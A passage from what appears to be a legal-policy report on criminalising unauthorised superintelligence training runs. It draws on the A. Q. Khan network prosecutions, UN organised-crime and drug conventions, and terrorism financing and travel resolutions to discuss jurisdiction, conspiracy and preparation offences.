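The sponsors could make agreement easier by copying Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor. American and Chinese laboratories would then continue under licence, and everyone else would have to stop. Such a text might avoid a veto, but it would do little to prevent superintelligence, because the licensed laboratories are the ones closest to building it. It would also revive Pakistan's complaint, since the states with the most advanced technology would write the rules for those without it.

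Negotiating a treaty first would be more promising. If the United States and China had accepted limits on their own developers, they could ask the Council to extend the treaty's penal duties to states that had not joined. Resolution 1540 has a similar relationship to the older weapons treaties. A Council resolution would reach state D faster than diplomatic pressure alone, and the charge of double standards would be much weaker. India, which has a great many software engineers, would presumably still object to an imposed rule.

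No published proposal appears to call for a Council resolution requiring states to criminalize superintelligence development. Miotti's draft treaty would have states report suspected developers to the Council, but their duties would come from the treaty. The nearest proposals concern weapons. *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (Cleobury, 2023) suggests that the main military users of AI declare that humans will remain responsible for decisions, and that the Council then endorse these declarations. The Council did something similar in 1995, when it took note of the nuclear powers' promises about when they would not use their weapons, but a resolution of this kind would not bind companies.

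Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that Resolution 1540 does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. This is true of its main prohibition, but the controls in paragraph 3 may already cover some models. They apply to "related materials", which include technology on a national control list that someone could use to design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. A state that listed an AI model because it could help design a pathogen would have to secure the model and control its export. A model without that ability would stay outside the resolution, however large its training run.

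## The A. Q. Khan network and the prosecution of a project spread over many states

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a smuggling network that by 2003 had supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with technology for making nuclear weapons. The network helped to prompt Resolution 1540. Like the example project, it had managers, engineers and workshops in different countries. Prosecutors in at least five countries opened cases against its members. They won several convictions, but hardly anyone went to prison after a verdict.

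### How the network divided the work

A uranium bomb needs uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. One way to raise the share is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in thousands of fast centrifuges. Khan learned how to do this in the Netherlands, where from 1972 he worked for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. According to *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (Ricke 2012), he translated secret documents about its centrifuges and could often take them home. When he left for Pakistan in December 1975, he knew both the designs and the firms that supplied the parts. He bought from those firms for Pakistan, and later used the same contacts to sell to other governments.

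For Libya the network set out to provide a complete enrichment plant, and divided the work as follows:

- **Pakistan:** Khan supplied the designs and the expertise.
- **Dubai:** B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rogues' gallery* (2006) describes as Khan's alleged right-hand man, placed orders, paid suppliers and arranged shipping.
- **Malaysia:** A precision engineering firm called SCOPE made centrifuge parts.
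- **Switzerland:** Friedrich Tinner, an engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco supplied valves, other equipment and technical advice.
- **Germany and South Africa:** Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, helped design the pipes that carry gas into and out of the centrifuges. Gerhard Wisser and his employee Daniel Geiges had them built near Johannesburg.
- **Turkey:** Two businessmen supplied motors and electrical equipment.

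In October 2003, authorities acting on American and British intelligence had the German owner of the cargo ship *BBC China* divert it to Taranto, Italy, on its way from Dubai to Libya. Searchers found five containers of centrifuge parts from Malaysia but missed a container of Turkish parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* (2008) incorrectly describes the cargo as South African. The South African pipework was still in containers near Johannesburg when police found it in 2004.

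Wooden boxes of centrifuge parts carried SCOPE's name, according to The Washington Times (2004). The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) records that officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 asked the Malaysian police for help on 10 November 2003. In December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It had been negotiating secretly since the spring, so it is debatable how much the seizure influenced the decision.

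### Six convictions

Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. These were the outcomes for eight of the most important:

| Person | Court and date | Offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich Tinner | Federal Criminal Court, Bellinzona, 25 September 2012 | Breaking the War Material Act | Two years, suspended |
| Urs Tinner | Same | Same | 50 months, already served |
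| Marco Tinner | Same | Same | 41 months, already served |
| Gotthard Lerch | Higher Regional Court, Stuttgart, 16 October 2008 | Breaking export controls | Five and a half years, with no further time in prison; payment of €3.5 million |
| Gerhard Wisser | High Court, Pretoria, 4 September 2007 | Illegal manufacture and trade in nuclear equipment; forgery | Three years' correctional supervision; 18 years in prison, suspended |
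| Daniel Geiges | High Court, Pretoria, 5 February 2008 | Illegal manufacture and trade in nuclear equipment | 13 years, suspended |
| B. S. A. Tahir | None | No charge | Four years' detention without trial |
| A. Q. Khan | None | Pardoned in February 2004 | House arrest until 2009 |

Sources differ on some of the sentences. Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner 2.4 years, probably a mistake for 3.4, since Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* and DW both report 41 months. South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007) lists Wisser's supervision separately from his 18 years of suspended imprisonment, but US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007) counts it as part of the 18. Ricke gives Lerch five years, but US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) and Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* both give five and a half.

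All six convictions came from plea bargains. Urs Tinner and Tahir spent the longest in custody, but Tahir never faced a court, and the Swiss court convicted Urs only after he had served his whole sentence awaiting trial.

Albright and Rietz, who attended the Swiss hearing, think the convictions are a strong deterrent. Butler, Salama and Spector (2006) had reached the opposite conclusion two years after President Bush declared the network broken, when most of Khan's accomplices were still free. Their view seems closer to how a supplier would judge the risk. The judges in Bellinzona heard that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from Tahir, and never established where all of it had gone.

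### Parts that were lawful where they were made

SCOPE does not appear in the table because Malaysian police decided that it had done nothing wrong. The prime minister, whose son controlled the company, called its parts "generic" and said they had many non-nuclear uses, according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004). Dawn also reported the police's conclusions that Tahir had never told the firm the truth about the parts and that the firm thought the business was legitimate. No trial tested those conclusions. Malaysia did not pass a general law on exports of sensitive goods until 2010.

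The lack of a suitable offence probably explains why Malaysia detained Tahir instead of charging him. It held him from May 2004 under the Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention (Taipei Times, 2008). The home minister told parliament that Tahir's activities could have brought economic sanctions on the country (Malaysiakini, *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*). A campaigner against the Act called this justification "dubious and misleading" (Aliran, *ISA detention of Tahir*). The government released Tahir in June 2008 but forbade him to go out at night (Lanka Business Online, *Malaysia releases Sri Lankan accused of nuclear links*, 2008).

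Detention removed Tahir from the network but did little to help prosecutors elsewhere. BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* reports that German judges threw out Tahir's testimony that Lerch had received €28 million.

In the example project, the data-centre owner in C would have a better excuse than SCOPE, which had drawings of what it was making. His staff can tell how much computation a customer uses, but usually not what it is for. If C's law punished only people who knowingly assisted a banned run, he would probably go free. C could instead make it an offence to host any run above the limit without first checking for a permit. He could then be convicted for failing to check, whatever the engineer had told him.

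### Export offences in place of weapons offences

European prosecutors mostly charged the network's suppliers with breaking export rules, partly because these offences are easier to prove. An exporter who ships a listed item without a licence is guilty whatever the buyer wants it for. But the penalties are those for breaking trade rules. In 1985 a court in Freiburg convicted a merchant, Albrecht Migule, of sending Pakistan an entire factory for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment centrifuges. It had left Germany in 62 consignments labelled as equipment for a chemical plant. He received a suspended sentence of eight months. According to Ricke, the maximum was then three years and is now fifteen in especially serious cases.

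In December 2005 a Dutch court sentenced Henk Slebos, a businessman who had known Khan since they were students, to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, for five unlicensed exports to Pakistan (Slijper 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*).

Lerch's case ended similarly. Under his plea bargain, prosecutors dropped the allegation that he had built and supplied a centrifuge system for Libya's bomb, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008). *Arms Control Today* reports that the government could not prove he had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme.

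South African law came closer to addressing the real wrong. Wisser pleaded guilty to manufacturing systems for the Libyan plant between 1999 and 2003, and separately to attempting to export them. The statutes were the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 1993 and the Nuclear Energy Act of 1999 (South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction, 2007). Manufacturing the systems was therefore a serious crime before anything left the country. His sentence was light only because the prosecutors agreed to suspend the prison term in return for his cooperation.

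This difference would matter even more for AI. In the example project, the engineer sends commands from B to chips already in C, so no goods cross a border during the training run. Unless a state's law treats remote use as an export, its prosecutors could not bring even the export charges that the Germans and the Dutch used as a weak substitute. They would need a direct offence of unauthorised training, modelled on South Africa's manufacturing charge.

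Another German case shows a danger in rules that officials can change quickly. Rudolf Ortmayer, the manager of a firm in Gelnhausen, exported about 26 tonnes of a zirconium alloy for reactor fuel rods to Pakistan between 1983 and 1986, declaring it as stainless steel. According to Ricke, a court in Hanau dropped these exports from the case because ministers had amended the export list by circulating the changes and treating silence as consent, and it was unclear whether the amendments were valid. The court convicted him only over exports after January 1987, when a new list approved at a cabinet meeting had taken effect. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a training threshold overnight, and the engineer's lawyer would ask whether the new number had become law in B.

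### Evidence that other governments held

German prosecutors first tried Lerch over enrichment equipment for Pakistan. He had worked for Leybold-Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum pumps, and prosecutors suspected him and a colleague of having the equipment built in Switzerland and sent on through France. Switzerland refused legal assistance for an export charge, so prosecutors instead charged the pair under the law against unfair competition, accusing them of taking company documents abroad. A court in Cologne acquitted both in 1992 for lack of proof.

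The second case began in November 2004, when Lerch was arrested in Switzerland, which then extradited him to Germany. Under the rule of speciality, a state that receives an extradited suspect may normally try him only for the offences the sending state has agreed to. US Embassy Berlin's *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007), a leaked diplomatic cable, reports that Switzerland allowed charges only under Germany's War Weapons Control Act. By 2008 Lerch also faced charges under the Foreign Trade Act, so the Swiss may have relaxed the condition. If C surrendered the engineer to A for smuggling chips, speciality would prevent A from trying her for the training run without C's consent. If A and C had matching offences, they could more easily agree on the right charge from the start.

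A Mannheim court began hearing the case in 2006 and suspended it that July. The embassy cable attributes the suspension to a dispute over which German court should try the case and to unanswered requests for foreign evidence. DW says it happened because Swiss authorities shredded bomb plans, but the Swiss government did not order their destruction until November 2007. BASIC's explanation, that the judges had excluded Tahir's testimony, is compatible with the cable's.

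Evidence was still scarce when the case resumed in Stuttgart. One of the prosecutors told American diplomats that, of fifteen requests for assistance to foreign governments, only those to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had brought a proper response, and that this was why the prosecutors had settled. The United States and Britain had answered in part or not at all. South Africa's refusal did the most damage, because much of the evidence was there. Germany had sent it ten requests by the end of 2007, and South Africa left eight unanswered. It replied informally to the other two that it would not cooperate until its own investigation was over, and showed no interest in letting Wisser testify by video.

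South Africa's prosecutors thanked six foreign governments, including those of the United States and Britain, for evidence or other help. An American energy official and two experts from US national laboratories, one of them retired, supplied affidavits for Wisser's plea agreement. The United States evidently could provide material for a trial when it chose to. It may have helped South Africa more partly because the case against Wisser depended less on people who had worked for American intelligence, but that is a guess.

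Secret evidence can also make a trial unfair to the accused. Lerch's lawyers complained that the Mannheim court would not let them take notes on secret files, according to JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006).

The same problems would arise with AI. State A might learn of a secret training run from an informant it could not expose, while States B and C each kept their records for their own trials. A treaty could reduce these problems by setting deadlines for answering requests, requiring members to allow testimony by video, and providing for the states involved to choose one of them to lead the prosecution. These measures would not oblige an intelligence agency to reveal a source, so ordinary business records, such as the data centre's logs and invoices, would be more useful to prosecutors than better intelligence.

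### The Swiss files

Swiss investigators had computer drives full of the network's designs. The Tinners had also been working for the CIA, under a million-dollar contract they signed with a front company in June 2003. American officials pressed the Swiss not to prosecute them. In 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, blocked any prosecution of the CIA officers involved and secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 files. It later explained that nuclear weapons designs had to be kept out of the wrong hands. Albright and Rietz argue that the cabinet acted under American pressure and hoped the case would collapse.

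The attempt to destroy the evidence failed because copies survived in Swiss archives and with foreign governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from these copies. But so much evidence was still missing that the judges feared a full trial would fail, because the defendants could claim it was unfair. They accepted a plea bargain with sentences that the court's president called the lowest possible. They gave little weight to the Tinners' work for the CIA, which they thought the Tinners had done mainly out of fear and for money.

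After the judgments became final, the government destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision and gave the agency a few documents it had requested, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. The government would have served the court better by also waiting for final judgments before it first destroyed files.

An AI case would create the same conflict, because a banned model would be both evidence and a hazard. The police in C would want to delete the engineer's model at once, and her lawyer would argue that she could not defend herself without it. The conflict would be easier to resolve if the offence were training a model with more than a set number of operations. Inspectors could then preserve the logs that record the count, have a defence expert check them, and delete the model before trial. If the offence depended on what the model could do, the court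 might have to keep a dangerous system working for years.

### Suspects with a government behind them

Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan put him under house arrest but refused to let foreign governments or the IAEA question him. In 1983 a Dutch court had sentenced him in his absence to four years for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. In 2008 Khan claimed that Pakistan's government had known everything. Albright and Rietz find that hard to believe, and think he acted without its authority in Libya and Iran. Either way, a public trial could have embarrassed the government and the army. Khan died in 2021 without standing trial over the network.

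Other governments also had reasons to avoid a trial. South African prosecutors tried to hold the proceedings against Wisser and Geiges in secret, but a newspaper and a free-speech group successfully opposed this. Wisser's plea mentioned equipment for a country other than Pakistan, but Geiges's plea did not include that passage. Sources told the Mail & Guardian that the country was Iran, a South African ally (*Nuclear traffic web stays secret*, 2008). The prosecutors denied hiding anything. They may have had other reasons to settle with Geiges, who was 69 and, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008), gravely ill with cancer.

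In the example project, A's government might have invested in the company or consider it essential to national defence. A duty to extradite or prosecute would give B and C grounds to complain if A did nothing. No state had such grounds against Pakistan when it pardoned Khan. Drafters could also state that a pardon before trial does not fulfil the duty. But Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government determined to protect its scientists would probably stay out of an AI treaty with such a clause.

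### No ship to stop

Diverting the *BBC China* required only a willing shipowner and a port. It gave investigators the parts, which led them to SCOPE within weeks. The trials came years later and did less to stop Libya. The plant was also so large that there was time to intervene. The Tinners admitted working on it from the late 1990s until 2003, and a German prosecutor said that Libya had still come nowhere close to a bomb.

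A large training run on 10,000 chips could finish in a little more than a day. Only data would travel between the engineer and the data centre, and she would normally encrypt it. After the run, she could send the model to D in a few hours and keep a copy. Seizing the centrifuge parts deprived Libya of them, but officials in C who seized the engineer's copy could not know how many others existed.

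The data centre is easier to find than a ship, since it cannot move and uses a lot of electricity. But nobody from outside C can lawfully enter it without C's consent, whereas the *BBC China* could be sent to a port in a cooperative country. Chips travel as cargo before they are installed, so customs officers could stop them in transit, as they stopped the centrifuge parts. The officers would have to act before the training run began, when the only crime might be a false customs declaration.

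## Organised crime and terrorism, where states must punish agreement and preparation

If customs officers find smuggled chips, or police learn of a planned training run, they can arrest someone only if that person has already committed a crime. Treaties and resolutions against organised crime and terrorism oblige governments to criminalize acts that come before the main offence, including agreeing to break the law, paying for others to do so, and travelling abroad to prepare. The treaties and resolutions had to accommodate differences between legal systems, and some of the resulting laws were so broad that courts narrowed them.

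### An agreement or a group

The United Nations opened its Convention against Transnational Organized Crime for signature in Palermo in December 2000, and more than 190 parties have since joined. Article 5 requires each party to make involvement in serious crime a separate offence from attempting or completing it. English and American law does this through conspiracy, in which the agreement itself is the crime. Many continental European countries had no general conspiracy offence and instead punished people for belonging to a criminal association. Parties may use either approach or both.

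Under the agreement model, a person commits an offence by intentionally agreeing with at least one other person to commit a serious crime for a purpose connected with financial or other material benefit. A state may also require that one of them act on the agreement. Under the participation model, a person commits an offence by intentionally taking an active part in a group's activities, knowing either its aim and general criminal activity or its intention to commit the crimes in question. If her own work is not criminal, she must also know that it will contribute to the group's criminal aim. Courts may infer knowledge and intent from the facts.

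The United Nations (2000) convention defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, and an organised criminal group as three or more people who act together over a period of time to commit such crimes for material gain. Neither definition mentions drugs or violence. If A, B and C all punished unauthorised training with up to five years in prison, the convention would probably cover the example project without amendment, since the company's managers and engineer make up a group of at least three working for profit. The prison terms in the Sanders bill would also meet the four-year threshold, but its industry ban for ordinary staff would not.

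This would make conspiracy charges more useful against AI projects, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the parties meant to carry out an unauthorised run, not that they meant to build superintelligence. The managers and the engineer would be guilty once they had agreed, before the data centre in C received any commands. If they had reserved 10,000 chips for two days, more than enough time to pass the banned threshold, a court could infer that they meant to pass it.

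The participation model would cover more of the staff. An accountant who paid the data centre, knowing that the run was illegal and that the payment would help it happen, would be guilty even if he had never agreed with anyone to carry it out. A recruiter who thought the company had a permit would not be guilty.

Neither model would cover a researcher who worked alone. A laboratory that wanted to cure diseases rather than earn money might also argue that it sought no material benefit, although a prosecutor could point to its salaries. An AI treaty could drop that condition.

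Article 10 requires states to hold companies liable, but lets them choose between criminal, civil and administrative liability. Article 12 is more useful because it requires states, as far as their legal systems allow, to make it possible to confiscate equipment "destined for use" in these crimes. This would include chips stored in a warehouse for a banned training run.

### The drug convention's proviso

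Twelve years earlier, the UN drug convention of 1988 had left governments much more discretion. It required every party to punish people who make or sell illegal drugs, and those who organise, manage or finance the trade. The duty to punish conspiracy, attempt and assistance was weaker, because it was "subject to" each state's constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system.

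The United Nations explains in its official commentary that conspiracy was "quite unknown" in some legal systems, and that some states might regard punishing a mere agreement as an attack on a fundamental freedom. Countries also disagreed about when an attempt begins. For example, asking the price of drugs on the illegal market would be preparation, which many countries do not punish, while making an unsuccessful offer might be an attempt.

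A government that objected to conspiracy could therefore leave it out of its law and still comply. The Palermo Convention closed this gap by requiring a state that rejects conspiracy to punish participation in a criminal group instead. An AI treaty should probably do the same. The commentary explains that such offences help prosecutors convict drug bosses who rarely touch the drugs, and they could also help convict managers in A who never touch the chips.

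The drug convention's rules on suppliers would also carry over well. Every party must punish people who intentionally make, transport or distribute equipment knowing that it will be used to produce illegal drugs. According to the commentary, the test requires both intention and knowledge because it is hard to extend criminal law into mostly lawful trade. Possessing such equipment with the same knowledge is a separate offence, subject to the constitutional proviso, because a person may buy equipment innocently and then keep it after learning what it is for.

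The data-centre owner in C could easily be in that position. Suppose he rents out his chips in good faith, and on the second day an employee notices that the customer has no permit. Under a clause modelled on the possession offence, he would have to stop the run or become a criminal. That is fairer than punishing him for what he did not know on the first day. It would still end a long run early, but it would do little about a run that took only a day.

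### Japan's seventeen-year delay

Japan signed the Palermo Convention in December 2000 but did not join until July 2017, largely because bills to create a conspiracy offence failed three times in parliament. The law that passed makes it a crime for people in an organised criminal group to plan any of 277 listed offences, once one of them has taken a preparatory step such as arranging money. An earlier version covered 676 offences.

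Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, wrote to Japan's prime minister in May 2017 that the bill was vague and could lead to more surveillance, since police must watch people closely to discover a plan. The government protested that the law applied only to organised criminal groups and that Japan needed it to join the convention. The country's bar association disputed that need, arguing that existing offences were sufficient.

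The government's answer only partly meets the objection, because police must investigate people before they know whether a group is criminal. The same would be true of AI. Inspectors can measure the electricity and count the chips that a training run uses, but an agreement between engineers exists only in meetings and messages. A country that enforced its AI law mainly through agreement offences would therefore need to read a good deal of private correspondence.

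Japan's delay also shows that giving states a choice between models can take a long time to work. Japan did not object to fighting organised crime and has a capable civil service, but it still needed almost seventeen years to settle one article.

### Conspiracies formed in another country

Suppose that during a video call, the managers in A and the engineer in B agree to carry out the run in C, where nobody has yet done anything. Article 15 of the Palermo Convention allows but doesn't require C to claim jurisdiction over an agreement made abroad with a view to committing a serious crime on its territory. A and B must cover offences committed on their own soil, and may also cover offences their nationals commit abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to cover their nationals abroad.

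If several states investigate the same conduct, Article 15 requires them to consult "as appropriate" and coordinate, but it does not rank their claims to jurisdiction. A government could consult and still withhold its evidence, as South Africa withheld evidence from German prosecutors in the Khan affair.

The duty to prosecute is also narrower than in the Hague formula. B must submit the engineer's case to its own prosecutors only if another state requests her extradition and B refuses solely because she is its national. The extradition article applies only if the offence is punishable in both states.

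Whether C could use its permission under Article 15 would depend on its own law. In the early 1970s, the English Court of Appeal held that a conspiracy was complete when the parties agreed, so an agreement made abroad was not a crime in England. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1973 because the conspirators had carried on with their plan in England.

In *Somchai Liangsiriprasert v. The Government of the United States of America* (1990), the Privy Council went further. American agents suspected a Thai man of conspiring to send heroin to the United States and lured him to Hong Kong, where they could seek his extradition. The court had to consider the equivalent case for Hong Kong, a conspiracy formed abroad to traffic drugs there, which nobody had yet acted on in the territory. Lord Griffiths found nothing in "precedent, comity or good sense" to stop a court from trying it. (Comity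 is the respect that states owe one another's laws.) In *Regina v Sansom* (1991), the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to conspiracies charged under the Criminal Law Act 1977.

If C followed this rule, its courts could try the managers and the engineer from the moment they agreed, but only if they came to C or another state sent them there.

American federal courts have traditionally looked for an overt act, a step, not necessarily criminal in itself, that a conspirator takes to carry out the plan. In *Ford v. United States* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy convictions of men seized on a British ship carrying liquor off California during Prohibition. The men had stayed at sea while their partners acted ashore. In *Rivard v. United States*, an appeals court relied on overt acts in the United States to approve the trial of foreigners for a drug conspiracy formed abroad.

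Judges have disagreed about whether US courts have jurisdiction over a plan made abroad that fails before it has any effect in the country. The court in *United States v. Daniszewski* noted precedents under which territorial jurisdiction over acts abroad requires an actual effect at home, while jurisdiction under the protective principle does not. A federal appeals court held in 1980 that intended effects are enough if the conspiracy statute does not require an overt act, as the drug conspiracy statute does not. Congress could also draft an AI offence without an overt-act requirement.

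The difference would matter for short runs. If C required an overt act on its territory, the crime might begin when the company opened an account with the data centre, which could be a day or so before the run passed the banned threshold. Under the *Liangsiriprasert* rule, the crime would begin weeks earlier, on the video call.

### Agreeing at home to a crime abroad

A has the opposite problem, because its managers agreed at home to an act that would take place in C. In 1957 the House of Lords held that English courts could not try people who had conspired in London to defraud a German government department. Parliament changed the general rule in September 1998, three weeks after the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland. It added a section to the Criminal Law Act 1977 that covers agreements connected with England to do something in another country, if the act would also be a crime there. The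 Attorney General must approve each prosecution, and the section does not apply to people acting for the Crown.

With a statute like this, A could prosecute the company's managers as soon as they or their agents had done the necessary planning in A, because C bans the run too. But if they had chosen chips in state D, which has no AI law, they would be protected by the condition that the run also be illegal where it takes place. An AI statute should omit that condition, since a company would choose D because the work was legal there. The exemption for people acting for the Crown would be just as damaging if a state laboratory did the planning.

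The American equivalent does not depend on foreign law but covers fewer crimes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Conspiracy Within The U.S. To Murder, Kidnap, Or Maim Persons*, Congress expanded section 956 of the federal criminal code in April 1996 to cover conspiracies in the United States to kill, kidnap or maim people overseas. The section also covers plots to damage certain property abroad. One of the conspirators must take a step in the United States to carry out the plan.

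A defendant challenged an older version of section 956 in *United States v. Elliott*, which concerned a plot against property in Zambia. He argued that the government could not punish a conspiracy if it had no power to punish the crime planned. The court disagreed because the agreement had been made on American soil. By the same reasoning, A could make it a crime for anyone in A to plan a training run in D. It would have to write a new offence, because section 956 protects people and property from violence and a training run immediately harms neither.

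### Paying, planning and travelling

Terrorism rules impose liability even earlier than conspiracy law does. According to a treaty document of the U.S. Congress, the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) came from a French-led initiative of the G8 group of large industrial countries. Only four states had joined it by September 2001. After the attacks that month, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001). Paragraph 1 required every state to criminalize the convention's main offence, and paragraph 2 added planning and preparation. In 2014, when thousands of foreigners were travelling to join the Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, the Council's *Resolution 2178* extended the duty to criminalize to cover travel for terrorist purposes.

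The three texts differ in what a prosecutor must prove about the accused person's state of mind:

| Rule | Conduct | What the accused must intend or know |
|---|---|---|
| Financing Convention, Article 2(1) | Providing or collecting funds | Act wilfully, and either intend the funds for terrorism or know that someone will use them for it |
| Financing Convention, Article 2(5)(c) | Contributing to a group's financing offence | Act intentionally, and either aim to further the group's crimes or know that it intends to commit the offence |
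| Resolution 1373, paragraph 1(b) | Providing or collecting funds | Act wilfully, with the same intention or knowledge as in Article 2(1) |
| Resolution 1373, paragraph 2(e) | Financing, planning, preparing, committing or supporting terrorist acts | Not specified |
| Resolution 2178, paragraph 6(a) | Travelling abroad, or trying to | Have the purpose of committing, planning, preparing or joining in terrorist acts, or of giving or receiving training |
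| Resolution 2178, paragraph 6(b) | Providing or collecting funds for such travel | Act wilfully, and either intend the funds for the travel or know that they will pay for it |
| Resolution 2178, paragraph 6(c) | Organising, recruiting for or otherwise facilitating such travel | Act wilfully |

Under Article 2(3) of the Financing Convention, the offence is complete even if nobody uses the money for a crime. Suppose an investor wires money to the company in A for a training run that she knows is illegal. Under an AI version of the article, she would be guilty when she sent it, even if the company went bankrupt before renting any chips. An investor who only suspected what the money was for would not be guilty, because the offence requires intention or knowledge. Many investors would be in this position, since a fund that buys a share in a company rarely asks which training runs the money will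 pay for.

The convention defines funds as assets of every kind, but this may not include chips. The International Court of Justice read the term more narrowly in 2024, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia. According to a reference article, *Terrorist Financing Convention*, the court held that the treaty covers the movement of funds and not the supply of weapons. A court could treat chips lent to a banned project like the weapons, so an AI clause should name chips and computing time separately.

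The rest of the Financing Convention is much stronger than the Palermo Convention. Each member must cover its nationals abroad and follow the Hague formula. Members may not treat the offence as political or accept ideology as an excuse. A similar rule in a superintelligence treaty would prevent an engineer from arguing in defence that humanity needed the finished model.

Article 11 also deals with states that extradite only for crimes committed on the requesting state's territory. If necessary, members must treat a financing offence as though it had also taken place in every state that has established jurisdiction over it under the convention. If an AI treaty included this clause, B could not refuse A's request on the ground that she had typed her commands at home.

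Financing rules also have an unusually effective enforcer in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It assesses countries' laws and lists the countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks more careful about dealing with them. Finance ministers who want cheap credit therefore have a reason to get the required laws passed, which reminders from the OPCW and the 1540 Committee do not give them. For AI, chip makers could check a similar list before shipping.

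UN Security Council Resolution 1373 is much vaguer about planning and preparation. It requires states to ensure that anyone who takes part in planning or preparing terrorist acts "is brought to justice", but does not define planning, preparation or terrorism. If an AI resolution used the same wording, one government could punish only people who meant to build superintelligence, while another could also jail a dealer who had carelessly sold them chips. Both could reasonably claim to have complied, and extradition between them would be difficult.

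The travel offence in Resolution 2178 applies to a state's nationals wherever they set out from, and to anyone else who leaves from its territory. An AI equivalent would let B arrest the engineer at the airport if she was flying to D to join a banned project. This would improve on the clause copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which she would commit no completed offence until she started work in D, where B's police could not reach her.

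But it would have gaps, because the resolution covers only travel to a state that is neither the traveller's home nor her state of nationality. An engineer who also held D's passport could go there freely. It would also not affect the original example project, whose engineer works from her desk in B. The remote equivalent of travel would be opening an account at a foreign data centre in order to carry out a banned run.

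Purpose would also be harder to prove for an AI researcher than for someone who packs a camouflage jacket and buys a one-way ticket to the Syrian border. AI researchers often move abroad for work, and their contracts and luggage might look the same whether they were joining a banned project or a permitted one on medical imaging.

### What governments did, and what courts allowed

In 2015 the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, the expert staff that monitors compliance with these resolutions for the Council, reviewed dozens of states affected by the travel of foreign fighters. It found few had comprehensive offences covering preparation or assistance, and many relied on older laws that might not stop people from leaving. Prosecutors also struggled to obtain usable evidence from Syria and Iraq.

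Other governments legislated quickly. Human Rights Watch counted more than 40 countries with new laws on foreign fighters by the end of 2016, and complained that many of the laws were vague enough to use against peaceful critics. When the Council adopted Resolution 2178, Martin Scheinin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, had warned that it imposed criminal-law duties on states without defining terrorism. A government could decide for itself who was a terrorist and then cite the resolution as its authority.

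The Council's answer is in the resolution itself, whose preamble states that all measures against terrorism must comply with human-rights law. Paragraph 5, on recruiting and equipping travellers, repeats the condition, but paragraph 6, which contains the criminal offences, does not. Governments could also reply that once a fighter had reached Syria it was too late to stop him. That is a good argument for an early offence, but it doesn't justify leaving terrorism undefined.

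The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, chose narrower wording than the UN Security Council in a 2015 protocol. Its travel offence covers going abroad to commit, contribute to or take part in a terrorist offence, or for training, and omits the words "planning" and "preparation". The travel must also be unlawful and intentional. European governments could therefore carry out most of what the Security Council wanted with an offence that courts could apply more predictably.

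Some countries have relied on prosecutors to limit how broad laws are applied. The UN commentary on the drug convention notes that prosecutors' discretion can protect people whose innocent conduct falls within a general offence, and that states without such discretion may need narrower definitions. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a student who had posted videos of attacks on British and American soldiers, but criticised Parliament for in effect leaving prosecutors to decide what should be criminal. The same criticism would apply to an AI law that covered every large computation and relied on prosecutors not to charge weather forecasters.

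In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld an offence of preparing serious violence that endangers the state, but only by reading it to require that the accused had firmly decided to commit the violence. If an AI law punished preparation for superintelligence and a court similarly required a firm decision to build it, nearly every engineer would be acquitted.

France's Constitutional Council went further in April 2017, when it reviewed the offence of preparing a terrorist attack alone. The law required, among other things, that the accused possess, seek, obtain or make dangerous objects. The Council struck out "seek", because a person may look for something without showing any will to prepare a crime. It also held that prosecutors could not prove terrorist intent from the preparatory acts alone, which must confirm an intention shown by other evidence.

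The MIRI draft presumes a project's aim from the size of the training run, which the French ruling forbids. To prove that aim, French prosecutors would need other evidence, such as a memo or a witness. If the offence were unauthorised training, they could use the reservation of chips as evidence that the engineer knew how large the run would be. Under the French ruling, a law against "seeking" chips would probably fail, but one against obtaining them for an unauthorised run might survive.

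## Human cloning and stem cells, where research bans follow scientists abroad

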